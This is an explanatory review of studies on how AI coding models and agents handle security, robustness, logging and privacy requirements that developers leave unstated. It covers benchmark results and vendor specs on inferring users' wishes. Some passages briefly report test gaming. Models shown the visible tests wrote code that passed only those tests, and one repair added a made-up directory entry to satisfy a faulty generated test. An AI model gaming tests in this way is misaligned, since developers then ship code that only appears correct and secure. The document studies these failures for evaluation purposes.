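| Business logic (43 tests) | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Input validation (38 tests) | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Agreement with the published interface (34 tests) | 13 | 13 | 14 |

The general standard helped with input validation as much as the system's own model did. It helped little with business logic, because no general standard can specify that managers may change only the courts they manage or that nobody may demote the last administrator. The medical records task in A.S.E 2.0 lacked the same kind of facts about users and permissions. The evidence comes from one application and one coding model, and some of the failures aren't security problems. Still, it suggests that the most valuable requirements are specific to the application, so the team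 has to write them itself.

### Security tests as the specification

A test can specify a requirement more exactly than a sentence can. Seeing the test that registers "pass1" would have shown Farinha's agent that short passwords had to work. A security test likewise shows what the attacker sends and what must not happen.

In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models security tests along with the task. They used 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks and divided each task's tests into a visible and a hidden set. The sets cover different kinds of behaviour or attack, so a model can't pass the hidden tests by memorising the visible inputs. They tested five models in nine combinations of model and benchmark, with five attempts per task.

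Showing the model all the visible tests before it wrote any code raised the share of programs that passed every hidden test by an average of 19.3 percentage points. Qwen3-32B gained most on CWEval, going from 22.2% to 73.3%. A generic reminder had lowered its score to 11.1%. Functional tests alone also helped the three models tested on CWEval, but less than functional and security tests together.

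The visible tests helped in seven of the nine combinations and hurt in two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, fell from 89.1% to 81.8% on CodeGuard+ tasks. With so few tasks, no comparison in the study was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Passing the visible tests was also less informative when the model had seen them. Among programs that passed every visible test, 18.8% failed a hidden one when the model had seen the visible tests, compared with 5.6% when it had worked from the description alone. More programs passed both sets when the model had seen the tests (316 instead of 201), but some handled only the attacks in those tests. One program that checked web addresses passed all the visible tests but failed hidden tests that used addresses with several subdomains, an embedded user name or encoded punctuation.

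In another condition, the models wrote code from the description and then received the results of any visible tests that had failed, with up to two chances to revise. This turned 80 failed programs into correct and secure ones without breaking any that had already succeeded. But a model could revise only after a visible test failed. All of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's CodeGuard+ programs written with the tests in view passed those tests, so it revised none of them, including the 18.2% that failed hidden tests.

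A developer has to know the attacks to write the security tests, and one who knows them could nearly write an oracle reminder. A model can write the tests instead, but then its guesses about what the developer wants become the specification. Al Mamun and Uddin's system generates tests before it writes any code, and keeps a repair only if the program does better on them. Of 291 repairs it kept, 71 made a program correct and secure by the benchmark's own tests, and 11 broke a program that had been both. In one of the 11, the generated test expected a directory listing to include the directory's own name, which such listings don't include. The repaired program added a made-up entry to the listing, and the test passed.

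## Commercial coding agents that choose for themselves or ask first

When a developer describes a feature without mentioning security, a commercial coding agent can choose defaults or ask what the program is for.

### Six requests for one web application

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, tested the defaults of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 in April 2026. Each agent received six requests for an application in which users manage data-processing jobs, and each request built on the code from the last. The requests covered accounts, file uploads, search, administrator pages, signed messages from an outside service, and settings for public launch. Each agent built the application three times in FastAPI and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript framework, for 12 sessions in all.

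The requests stated many security requirements, such as a login for every job page and a valid signature on every outside message. They left open how to hash passwords, whether to slow down repeated login attempts, and similar choices. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests with fixed pass conditions. Twenty-five checked the stated requirements, and eight checked protections that nobody had asked for.

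Claude Code and Codex were practically tied. Claude Code passed 127 of the 150 tests of stated requirements (84.7%), and Codex passed 125 (83.3%). Of the 48 tests of unrequested protections, Claude Code passed 20 (41.7%) and Codex passed 19 (39.6%).

The drop from about 84% to about 40% depends a good deal on which eight protections the researchers chose to test. Both agents always passed the same three tests and always failed the same four, so their results varied on only one. Three of the four tests they always failed were for response headers, which are short instructions to the browser that developers often add together with one package. Counting the headers as a single protection would raise the agents' scores to 56% and 53%.

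| Unrequested protection | Claude Code, 6 sessions | Codex, 6 sessions | Whom it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding whether an email address has an account | 6 | 6 | Someone collecting users' addresses |
| Keeping uploads inside their folder | 6 | 6 | A visitor who uploads a file with a malicious name |
| Handling negative page numbers | 6 | 6 | Anyone who sends odd input |
| Rejecting the password "a" | 2 | 1 | Someone guessing passwords |
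| Slowing repeated failed logins | 0 | 0 | Someone guessing passwords |
| Each of three security headers | 0 | 0 | Mostly other websites and eavesdroppers |

### The attackers these defaults allow for

All 12 applications stored passwords with a slow, salted hash, which protects users if someone copies the database. But nine accepted "a" as a password, and none slowed further attempts after 20 quick failed logins. An attacker could therefore guess a weak password through the login page without copying the database.

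It's hard to think of a threat model that would justify this combination. A developer might leave the choice of password to users, but that makes unlimited guessing more dangerous. A simpler explanation is that nearly every login example an AI model learns from hashes the password, while far fewer limit attempts. The agents may have copied the usual components without assuming any particular attacker.

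The protection for email addresses looks just as much like habit. The applications didn't reveal at login whether an address had an account, but another test required them to reject a second registration with the same address, which normally reveals the same thing. Even the safe upload names may come partly from the request, which required the job's number in each file name.

Ong and Vikati suggest a more charitable explanation for the missing login limits, which is that many companies slow down repeated requests before they reach the application, for instance with Cloudflare, a service that filters web traffic. An agent that expected such a filter would have been right to leave the limit out. But its code would look the same as that of an agent that had never considered password guessing, so the result can't show which explanation is correct.

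FastAPI publishes a description of every address in an application unless the developer turns it off. When the last request asked for production settings, both agents left the machine-readable description public. Codex also left up the interactive pages where a visitor can try out each address, while Claude Code's applications returned "not found" for them. A public description saves an attacker some work, though it doesn't give access by itself.

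The clearest difference between the agents was where they got their security code. Claude Code always installed bcrypt, a popular password-hashing package, and always used a package for login tokens, the signed strings that prove a user has logged in. Codex hashed passwords with functions built into the programming language, and in at least two of its six sessions it wrote the token code itself. A reviewer could accept either approach, since using packages reduces the risk of mistakes in homemade security code but adds the risk that criminals will slip malicious code into a package, as had happened to the widely used package axios that March. Ong and Vikati warn that one of Codex's homemade versions ignored the field that names the signing method, which attackers sometimes set to "none". That seems minor if the program computes the same signature whatever the field contains, but a reviewer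 would have to read the code to check.

The framework had more effect than the agent. In FastAPI, Claude Code passed 96% of the tests of stated requirements in every session and Codex passed 92%. In Next.js, scores ranged from 56% to 92%. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between the frameworks to six tests that FastAPI's ready-made parts make easier to pass. The other half includes failures to follow the request. In two of three Next.js sessions, Claude Code's upload page accepted ".exe" files. The request allowed only two types of data file, so a better guess about the developer's wishes wouldn't have prevented this failure.

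Three sessions per combination are enough to show a consistent habit, such as using bcrypt, but not a small difference in scores. Even the four-point difference in FastAPI is doubtful, because one passage attributes it to Codex's hashing method failing the password test, while according to another the method passes. Both companies have released several newer models since April.

### Eighty gaps to fill

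Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has tracked how secure the code from more than 100 models is by default since 2025. For the *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models completed 80 functions. In each function, a comment describes what the missing code should do, and at least one secure and one insecure solution would fit. The instructions don't mention security. Veracode uses its own analyser to judge whether the code is secure and doesn't systematically check whether it works.

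The average security score was 55% in the first report and 56% for the eleven models tested in summer 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, while six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in October 2025 (Veracode, 2025), so the best score fell slightly, by about three tasks. Across the whole series, reasoning models averaged 56% and other models 51%.

The company describes this as a ceiling. But the tasks cover just four weaknesses, in equal numbers, and the averages for each are far apart:

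| Weakness | Average security score, all models |
|---|---|
| Outdated or weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

The average is near 50% because models mostly avoid two of the four weaknesses and mostly fail to avoid the other two. Testing a different four could have produced almost any figure, so the 56% isn't an estimate of how much AI-written code is vulnerable. The lack of change over time is more informative because the tasks stayed the same.

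Veracode has a good explanation for the split. As the BaxBench results also suggested, a model can learn safe database queries as a fixed pattern. But whether text needs cleaning before it goes into a page depends on where the text came from, and a single function often doesn't show that. Veracode also avoided variable names that would reveal the source. Code that inserts the text unchanged is safe only if the text is trustworthy or another function has already cleaned it. In a real project, either condition might hold, and cleaning the text twice would make "Tom & Jerry" appear on the visitor's screen as `Tom &amp; Jerry`.

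Veracode calls the problem "an architectural limitation" that more training data won't solve. BaxBench gives some reason to doubt this, because its forum and logger tasks have these same two weaknesses and a reminder made most of the answers secure. The cases aren't equivalent, since the models in BaxBench wrote the whole application and could see that the text came from visitors. Running Veracode's 80 tasks with a reminder would show how much of the failure comes from the missing context and how much from the missing request.

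Veracode's flat results also contrast with those from SusVibes, where the secure share among correct solutions roughly tripled during 2026. Unlike Veracode's prompts, every SusVibes prompt in that comparison asks for good security practice. Newer models may have become better at writing secure code when asked, but hardly better at doing so unasked. The near-constant secure share on the BaxBench prompt that doesn't mention security fits that explanation. It is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks, the scoring and the use of agents also differ.

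### Planning that skipped the important question

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes a design, offers the developer options and waits for approval before it writes code. This would be a natural time for the agent to ask about users and attackers. Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) compares plan mode with the default mode, in which the agent starts work immediately. Datadog sells code security tools and used one of them in the test.

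The tester gave the same request to Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Composer 2.5 in Cursor and GPT-5.5 in Codex, once in each mode, producing six applications. The request was for a small "document portal" where people can log in, upload files, search documents and comment, and administrators can manage users. When an agent offered options in plan mode, the tester chose the recommended or top one. Datadog's analyser then scanned the code, and Sonnet 5 reviewed all six applications for flaws.

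In every application, any logged-in user could open any other user's documents. Apart from that, the results were mixed:

| Model | Analyser findings, default mode | Analyser findings, plan mode | Another flaw, default mode | Another flaw, plan mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 1 | 0 | Password-reset links didn't work | Only some pages had protection against forged requests |
| Composer 2.5 | 29 | 2 | Upload check trusted the file type that the visitor declared | Token secret fell back to a value written in the code |
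| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 3 | Replies could contain live password-reset tokens | Response times at login revealed which accounts exist |

The analyser's count was a poor measure of danger. With Composer 2.5, plan mode cut the findings from 29 to 2 but also produced the worst flaw of the six. If nobody sets a secret when installing the application, it signs its login tokens with "dev-secret-change-me", and anyone who has seen the code can log in as an administrator. Ong and Vikati's last request had told the agents to make the application stop if the secret was missing.

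Datadog Security Labs found no meaningful link between plan mode and safer code. The test can't support much more than that, because it covered only one application per model and mode, and one of the tested models was the reviewer. The article also contradicts itself about the default version of Sonnet 5's application. It first describes protection against forged requests and limits on login attempts, then says in its comparison that this version had neither.

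At least three of the six applications limited requests to their login functions although the prompt didn't mention it, compared with none of the 12 in April. Either the newer models or the different request could explain the change. Still, the change suggests that a list of an agent's defaults goes out of date within months.

### Who may read the documents

After the same flaw appeared six times in the Datadog test, the tester reviewed the prompt and saw that it never limited users to their own files. The article still treats the missing check as a critical vulnerability and concludes that models appear unable to work out such rules for themselves.

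The prompt arguably implies that users should be able to read each other's documents. It asks for a portal where people search documents and comment on them, and a comment box would be of little use if only the owner could open the file. In at least two applications, the agent did check ownership before deleting a document, so access worked as it does in a shared library, where colleagues may read everything but can't delete each other's files. All six agents may have built roughly what the developer wanted if the portal was for a small team. If it was for a law firm's clients, all six created a serious confidentiality problem, because clients could read each other's documents.

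In the April study, one sentence was enough to get the agents to restrict access. The first request said "Users should only see their own jobs", and all six FastAPI applications enforced the rule. Since the agents could write an ownership check, its absence from the document portal was either a specification failure or a correct guess, depending on a fact only the developer knew.

The agents could have asked for this fact in plan mode, but none did. Sonnet 5 asked about the deployment, the frontend framework and the database layer. GPT-5.5 asked where to host the site, because the hosting service named in the prompt can't run a server program. These are sensible questions, but a developer who got the answers wrong would find out fairly soon, whereas they might not discover that access to documents was open until a client complained.

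Because the tester always accepted the recommended option, the answers gave the agents no information about what the developer wanted. The experiment therefore measured the effect of planning, not of asking questions. A better test would give the tester a fixed set of facts about the deployment, then check whether the agent asked for the relevant ones and used them.

### What the companies say their models should do

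Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should treat a user's unstated wishes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, lists several things to consider in a request. One is "background desiderata", defined as "implicit standards and preferences a response should conform to", which a user might not mention even when describing their goals. In its example, someone with a program in one language probably doesn't want the answer in another.

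Password hashing fits this definition well. People who ask for a login page don't list hashing among their goals, but almost all of them would object if it were missing. Under the same rules, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, though it needn't fix them. It shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

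OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values in the new version is care, which includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Hashing passwords is one of the most settled professional norms in programming.

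OpenAI's new Model Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases the user didn't foresee, but that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should seek clarification as needed.

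Agents complicate this, because people use them partly to avoid answering questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the October revision, says agents should fill in missing details while limiting side effects. It calls a default the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and notes that the model rarely knows the user's full situation or how they will use the result.

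The measured behaviour only partly matches these documents. The agents in the April study always hashed passwords, the most familiar implicit standard, but ignored others that a professional would probably have raised, such as a minimum password length. Ong and Vikati conclude that the agents "are literal", which is one of the two mistakes the Spec now describes. However, the study predates the new Spec, and the agents ran on their own with nobody to answer questions.

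Datadog's test is a fairer check on the rule about asking, at least for Claude, because it took place seven months after Anthropic published the constitution and someone was there to answer. The prompt seems genuinely ambiguous about who may read an uploaded document, but Sonnet 5 didn't ask. It should have asked even if the wording made it fairly confident that documents were meant to be shared, because the consequences of guessing wrong were serious.

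Neither company's general principle settles the less familiar cases. Professionals disagree about whether a login limit belongs in the application, and even a ban on the password "a" could hinder work on a prototype. The people who log in to the application also have an interest in the answer. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect its users' decisions about matters "within their own life and purview", but it's doubtful that other people's passwords fall within a developer's purview in the way that a choice of programming language does.

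### Asking or choosing a safe default

The best argument for asking is that some of the missing facts aren't in the request or the code. Even a highly capable model can't infer from them whether the portal is for colleagues or for rival clients. No default suits both cases, because keeping documents private would make a shared library useless to colleagues, and opening them to all users would expose clients' documents to their rivals.

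Even so, leaving documents open by mistake is worse than making them private by mistake, because everything appears to work. If they're private, the first colleague who can't open a file will complain, and the developer can change the setting. An agent that can't ask therefore has a reason to choose the stricter setting and tell the developer, provided that the developer can easily reverse that choice.

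Asking first also has drawbacks. If an agent asked about every weakness that the SusVibes agents listed, the developer would face seven or eight questions per feature, most of them irrelevant, and would soon stop reading them. If an agent working alone overnight stopped to ask a question, the developer would find an unfinished program in the morning.

Many users also couldn't answer a technical question such as "Do you want object-level authorisation?", because it requires roughly the knowledge they hoped the agent would supply. The agent can get the same decision by asking "Should every user be able to open every document?", which anyone who has commissioned a document portal can answer.

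Recommending an answer makes a question quicker to answer, but the recommendation partly acts as a default. Datadog's tester always accepted the recommendation by design, and a hurried developer might get into the habit of doing the same. If the agent recommended "all users can read all documents", the result could be the same six open portals, except that the developer would appear to have agreed to them.

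Asking the developer whether to hash passwords seems pointless. Almost nobody wants them stored in plain text, and hashing takes only a few lines of code. A "yes" also wouldn't ensure a good method, since some of the freelancers who were asked to store passwords securely still chose poor ones. The case for adding a login limit without asking is less clear, but a generous limit would rarely bother a legitimate user, and the agent can mention it in its closing message in case the developer already has one elsewhere. Asking who may see or change what is a much better use of the developer's attention, because the sensible default depends on the organisation.

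The evidence for this division is still limited, since neither product test had a developer supply the missing facts in reply to a question. Most benchmarks can't provide that evidence in their present form. BaxBench, for instance, requires a finished program from a single prompt, so a model that replied by asking who would use the application would fail both the functional and the security tests.

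## Vague requests for robustness and privacy

Requests for code also leave out qualities other than security, or mention them in a word or two, such as "readable" or "fast". Far fewer studies have tested how models respond to such requests, and there is hardly any direct evidence on privacy.

### Ten wordings of one requirement

Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RobuNFR*, tested whether models write equally good code when a request expresses the same requirement in different ways. They covered code design, readability, performance and reliability, by which they mean handling errors and unexpected input. They used three methods:

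1. They worded each requirement in ten ways.
2. They compared an older and a newer version of the same model.
3. They compared stating the requirement along with the task and asking for it after the code was finished.

The tasks were short Python problems from two standard sets, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427). One was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. When the prompt didn't mention performance, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a program that checked every number and ran out of time. With the instruction to "optimize for performance", it used a fast formula that gave wrong answers, but with "keep performance in mind" it found the right formula.

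The table shows the share of MBPP problems solved, averaged over ten wordings. The standard deviation across the wordings, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Model | No extra requirement | Code design | Readability | Performance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.8% (0.5) | 67.7% (1.4) | 68.8% (1.5) | 66.6% (1.9) | 42.9% (13.9) |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% (0.6) | 73.4% (1.1) | 75.0% (0.9) | 74.1% (0.7) | 71.6% (0.9) |
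| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% (0.3) | 70.9% (2.6) | 73.4% (2.6) | 72.0% (1.8) | 69.3% (1.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.4% (0.0) | 64.7% (5.5) | 61.6% (7.8) | 70.7% (2.4) | 47.5% (4.2) |

Across all the tests, adding a requirement raised the average standard deviation from 0.48 to as much as 2.48. Correctness fell most for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose score on a stricter version of MBPP dropped 39%, from 52.9% to 32.0%, with the reliability requirement. GPT-4o lost much less, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

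The ten wordings are also less alike than the comparison assumes. A language model wrote them, and the ones for reliability include "Implement multiple exception handling strategies" and "Experiment with various ways to handle exceptions". A programmer given either instruction for a three-line function might also add too much exception handling. Part of the variation therefore comes from models following instructions that differ in meaning.

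The requirements changed the code. On HumanEval, GPT-4o went from about one exception-handling statement in 385 lines to one in 11 when asked for reliability. That count doesn't show whether the statements were useful, and some weren't. One task asks for a function that returns False if three sides don't form a right-angled triangle, and gives the sides 1, 2 and 3 as an example. With the reliability requirement, a model's code raised an error for those sides because they can't form any triangle. This was a mistake, because the task had already specified that the function should return False for them.

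Another failure looks more like a fault in the test. The task required dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy, and a model told to avoid "code smells" (signs of poor design) enforced a four-digit year. Its code failed a test that treated "03-15-957" as valid. Lin and colleagues count this as the model's error, although the model followed the format given in the task.

### Asking afterwards, and asking a newer model

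Asking for a quality after the code was finished usually broke more programs than asking for it at the start. These are averages over six models and versions:

| Problems solved | HumanEval, asked at the start | HumanEval, asked afterwards | MBPP, asked at the start | MBPP, asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code design | 81.7% | 72.4% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| Readability | 83.5% | 76.1% | 69.9% | 57.4% |
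| Performance | 81.3% | 77.0% | 70.5% | 68.5% |
| Reliability | 77.7% | 72.8% | 58.0% | 61.0% |

With no extra requirement, the models solved 84.6% of HumanEval and 71.6% of MBPP. Asking for better design after the code was written reduced code smells by two thirds on both sets, compared with 44% on HumanEval and 13% on MBPP when the requirement came with the task. But in the simplified template that the paper prints, the later request includes only the code and not the original task, so the model may have had to guess which behaviour to preserve. When a developer makes the request in the same conversation, the task stays in the model's context.

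Model updates had a smaller effect. Between two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the share of problems solved changed by at most 2.2% of its earlier value. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the largest change was 6.9%. Without extra requirements, the newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on MBPP but worse on HumanEval. The paper also reports a 33.7% drop for Claude 3.5, but this compares Sonnet with Haiku, which are different models, so it isn't evidence about updates. The starting figure for that drop also matches GPT-4o's score, not Sonnet's.

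*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (Pereira, 2026) repeats the wording test on HumanEval with GPT-5.4 and tests whether a more detailed requirement helps. One condition stated the requirement in a single line, such as "Avoid code smells in the implementation." The others gave constraints and acceptance criteria based on ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, either as prose or as structured data.

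The fuller text reduced style warnings for all four requirements and made the results vary less between wordings. For performance, the prose version cut warnings from 0.88 to 0.69 per ten lines. Prose and structured data worked about equally well. These reductions are consistent with the longer text specifying an interpretation that a short phrase leaves open, though the ten longer versions also shared more of their wording, which would reduce the variation anyway.

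Correctness didn't reliably improve, and slightly fewer programs passed the extended tests with the fuller text on error handling. A general standard can require a model to handle faults, but it can't specify whether a particular function should return False or raise an error.

### Checks that nobody requested

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, looked at what models do when a request doesn't mention robustness. Four small open models (1.3 to 7 billion parameters) wrote 230 Java functions taken from real projects. The researchers then compared the conditions in each function that compiled, such as "is the list empty?", with those in the original human code. Let A be the model's set of conditions and B the human's. Their index is:

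RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B|) / |B| − 1

On average, 43.1% of the functions had an index below zero, which classes them as less robust than the human code. But the researchers set α to 1, which reduces the numerator to the number of conditions in A. A negative index therefore shows only that the model wrote fewer conditions than the human did. An irrelevant check can make up for a missing one, and an ordinary branch in the program's logic counts as much as a defensive check.

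The researchers also read 400 of the low-scoring functions, which is better evidence. More than 90% of the problems they found were missing conditions, most often a check for null, Java's marker for a missing value. About 70% of the problems were in the first line, where a function normally checks its input.

In 69% of the places where a check was missing, "if" was among the model's three most probable next words. Li and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the need for a check. However, many lines of Java begin with "if", so it might also rank high in places where no check is needed, which the analysis didn't include.

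An explicit instruction to validate input, check boundaries and handle errors raised the average number of conditions in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's functions from 1.76 to 2.06, close to the human average of 2.03. The same instruction slightly lowered the number for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. When the researchers instead made the smaller model write "if" whenever the word was among its top three choices, its functions averaged 5.40 conditions, and the share that passed their tests fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. The index counts extra conditions as extra robustness, but many of these were probably unnecessary.

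Other studies also found missing checks. In *TypePilot* (2025), no model correctly handled a negative age in Scala code, and a prompt asking for robust code helped only slightly. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examined 450 construction-safety scripts and found that GPT-4o mini's scripts ran most often but included error handling least often. According to *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), models often fetch a web address supplied by a user without checking it, because the prompt doesn't mention the danger.

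Nobody wants a program to accept a negative age, so a model can safely infer that the user wants a check. It's harder to infer what the program should do when the check fails. A web form should probably ask again, while an overnight job processing a million old records might do better to skip the bad one.

### Logging that projects expect

Programs keep logs so that engineers can find out what went wrong, but requests rarely mention them. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Of the 1,308 with a visible task description or instruction file, 61 (4.7%) included an instruction about logging.

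Without instructions, agents followed many of the projects' habits. For example, their log messages were about as long as people's in 49 of 77 projects. In 45 of the 77, however, they changed logging in a smaller share of their submissions than people did.

Logging instructions had little visible effect. Agents followed five of the 15 logging requests in task descriptions (three of the 11 specific ones and two of the four vague ones). These numbers are far too small to show whether specific wording helps. Agents followed only three of 36 requests to add logging that appeared in instruction files, but some agents may never have received the file.

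More logging can also conflict with privacy. A log line that helps an engineer trace a failed login may contain the user's password or access token, so following both "log everything useful" and "protect users' data" may require a compromise that neither phrase specifies. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026) sorts security faults in logging code into four categories and ten patterns.

### Browser extensions that expose private data

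A browser extension may be able to read a person's cookies, bookmarks and browsing history. For *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote 140 requests for Chrome extensions, based on real extensions with known vulnerabilities. Nine models answered each request up to 12 times. A standing instruction gave the models a generic reminder to "Ensure the extension works correctly and securely". An analyser then checked whether untrusted messages could reach sensitive data or functions. The researchers didn't test whether the extensions worked.

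| Model | Scenarios with a flaw in any attempt | Flawed extensions, share of 1,680 attempts | Login and identity, flawed scenarios | Cookie management, flawed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 6.8% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.0% | 11.6% | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.7% | 7.0% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44.3% | 14.9% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.0% | 11.0% | 4 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
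| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 11.8% | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| o3-mini | 28.6% | 11.5% | 4 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 18.6% | 6.4% | 3 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 16.5% | 3 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The paper's headline range of 18% to 50% comes from the first column, which counts a scenario as vulnerable if any of its 12 attempts was flawed. A developer usually accepts one answer, so the second column, with rates of 6% to 16%, better reflects the risk. The totals for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 also seem to be swapped, since the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 55 flawed scenarios for Llama and 70 for DeepSeek-V3.

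Liu and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 did, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, also a reasoning model, had the lowest rates of any model.

The most common flaw exposed stored data such as cookies or browsing history. In one scenario, an extension manages logins for the US patent office's website. GPT-4o wrote code that accepted messages from outside the extension and replied with the login cookie, without checking who had asked. The researchers then gave the model more explicit instructions, such as to avoid leaking data to external sources and to validate where input came from. In the published example, the new version listened only for messages from the extension's own parts. This suggests that the first version was flawed because the request was underspecified, but the paper doesn't report how often explicit instructions help.

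When the researchers added detail about how the original extensions worked or which browser functions they used, however, the vulnerability rate rose for most models, in some cases to 60% or higher. The originals were vulnerable, so these descriptions may have led the models to copy an unsafe design.

All of these flaws let an outsider reach the data. An extension that sent a person's whole browsing history to its own developer might well pass the same analysis.

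### Android apps that handle more data than they need

*Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) comes closer to measuring privacy itself. It studies data minimisation, the principle that a program should handle only the personal data its purpose requires. The principle is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and of similar laws in California and China.

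Researchers wrote 30 requests for complete Android apps that described only what the app should do, such as showing the weather at the user's location. They gave the requests to three models and the coding tool Cursor, then checked the output for ten kinds of unnecessary data handling.

| Faults found in 30 apps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups with no limits on their contents | 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
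| Permission requested before it is needed | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| More data read than needed | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sensitive data in logs | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sensitive data stored unencrypted | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Data kept too long | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Mishandled fingerprints or face scans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three other kinds | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 46 | 57 | 59 | 57 |

Backups make up about half of the total. Android backs up an app's data unless the developer restricts it, so a model commits this fault whenever it leaves out the restriction. Of 9,875 popular apps that the researchers examined, 46% had the same fault. With fingerprints, Android's default protects the data, because Android does the matching itself and tells the app only whether it succeeded. Android's defaults could explain both results even if the models assumed nothing about privacy, though Liao and Xing conclude that the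 models learned bad habits from real apps.

It's also debatable whether every unrestricted backup is a fault. Someone who loses a phone will probably be glad that a notes app backed up all their notes, but won't need a backup of its login token.

When the researchers added their own coding guidelines to the requests, the count fell to zero for all four systems. The systems could evidently follow these rules, so the original omissions look like specification failures. But the guidelines describe the same practices the researchers then checked for, so adding them was close to giving an oracle reminder. The comparison also doesn't show whether the apps still worked.

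### What "privacy-friendly" would have to mean

No published study appears to have tested what models write when asked only for "privacy-friendly" or "GDPR-compliant" code. Liao and Xing tested a request with no mention of privacy and one with detailed guidelines, but nothing in between. There is also no good evidence on whether such a phrase would lead a model to write code that asks users for consent or deletes their data after a sensible time.

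Much of the research on privacy and code models is about models revealing personal data from their training, rather than about privacy in the code they write. This is the main privacy concern in *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*, in which Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) reviewed 146 studies, 16 of them on privacy. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) tests for the same kind of leak. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) does cover the code itself, linking more than 1,900 hand-labelled violations to articles of the GDPR, but it tests whether tools can find violations, not whether models write code that contains them.

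One reason for the gap is that privacy is harder to score than security. An exploit gives a fairly clear result, since the attacker either gets the file or doesn't. But if an app keeps its users' locations for five years and shows them only to authorised staff, an exploit may reveal nothing. Whether five years is too long depends on the app's purpose. A weather app needs a location for a few seconds, while a running app is partly for keeping old routes.

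The law complicates this further, because one country may require a retention period that another prohibits as too long. Consent is also hard to judge from code, which may show that a user ticked a box but not whether they understood what they agreed to. *From Legal Text to Tech Specs* (2025) had models apply the definition of consent in California's privacy law to descriptions of software and suggest changes, and reports that it is still hard to tell whether such changes satisfy the law.

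The developer's wishes are also a less suitable standard for privacy than for security. Developers and users mostly agree that strangers shouldn't get into the system, but a developer may want to collect data that users would rather keep private. Code can then do exactly what the developer intended and still violate the users' privacy.

A program can check some parts of privacy, such as whether an app requests a permission it never uses or writes a password to its log. It can't determine from the code alone whether the app should collect the data it does. On the photo-sharing page, for example, removing the coordinates from each picture would protect someone who posts from home but break a site where birdwatchers map their sightings.
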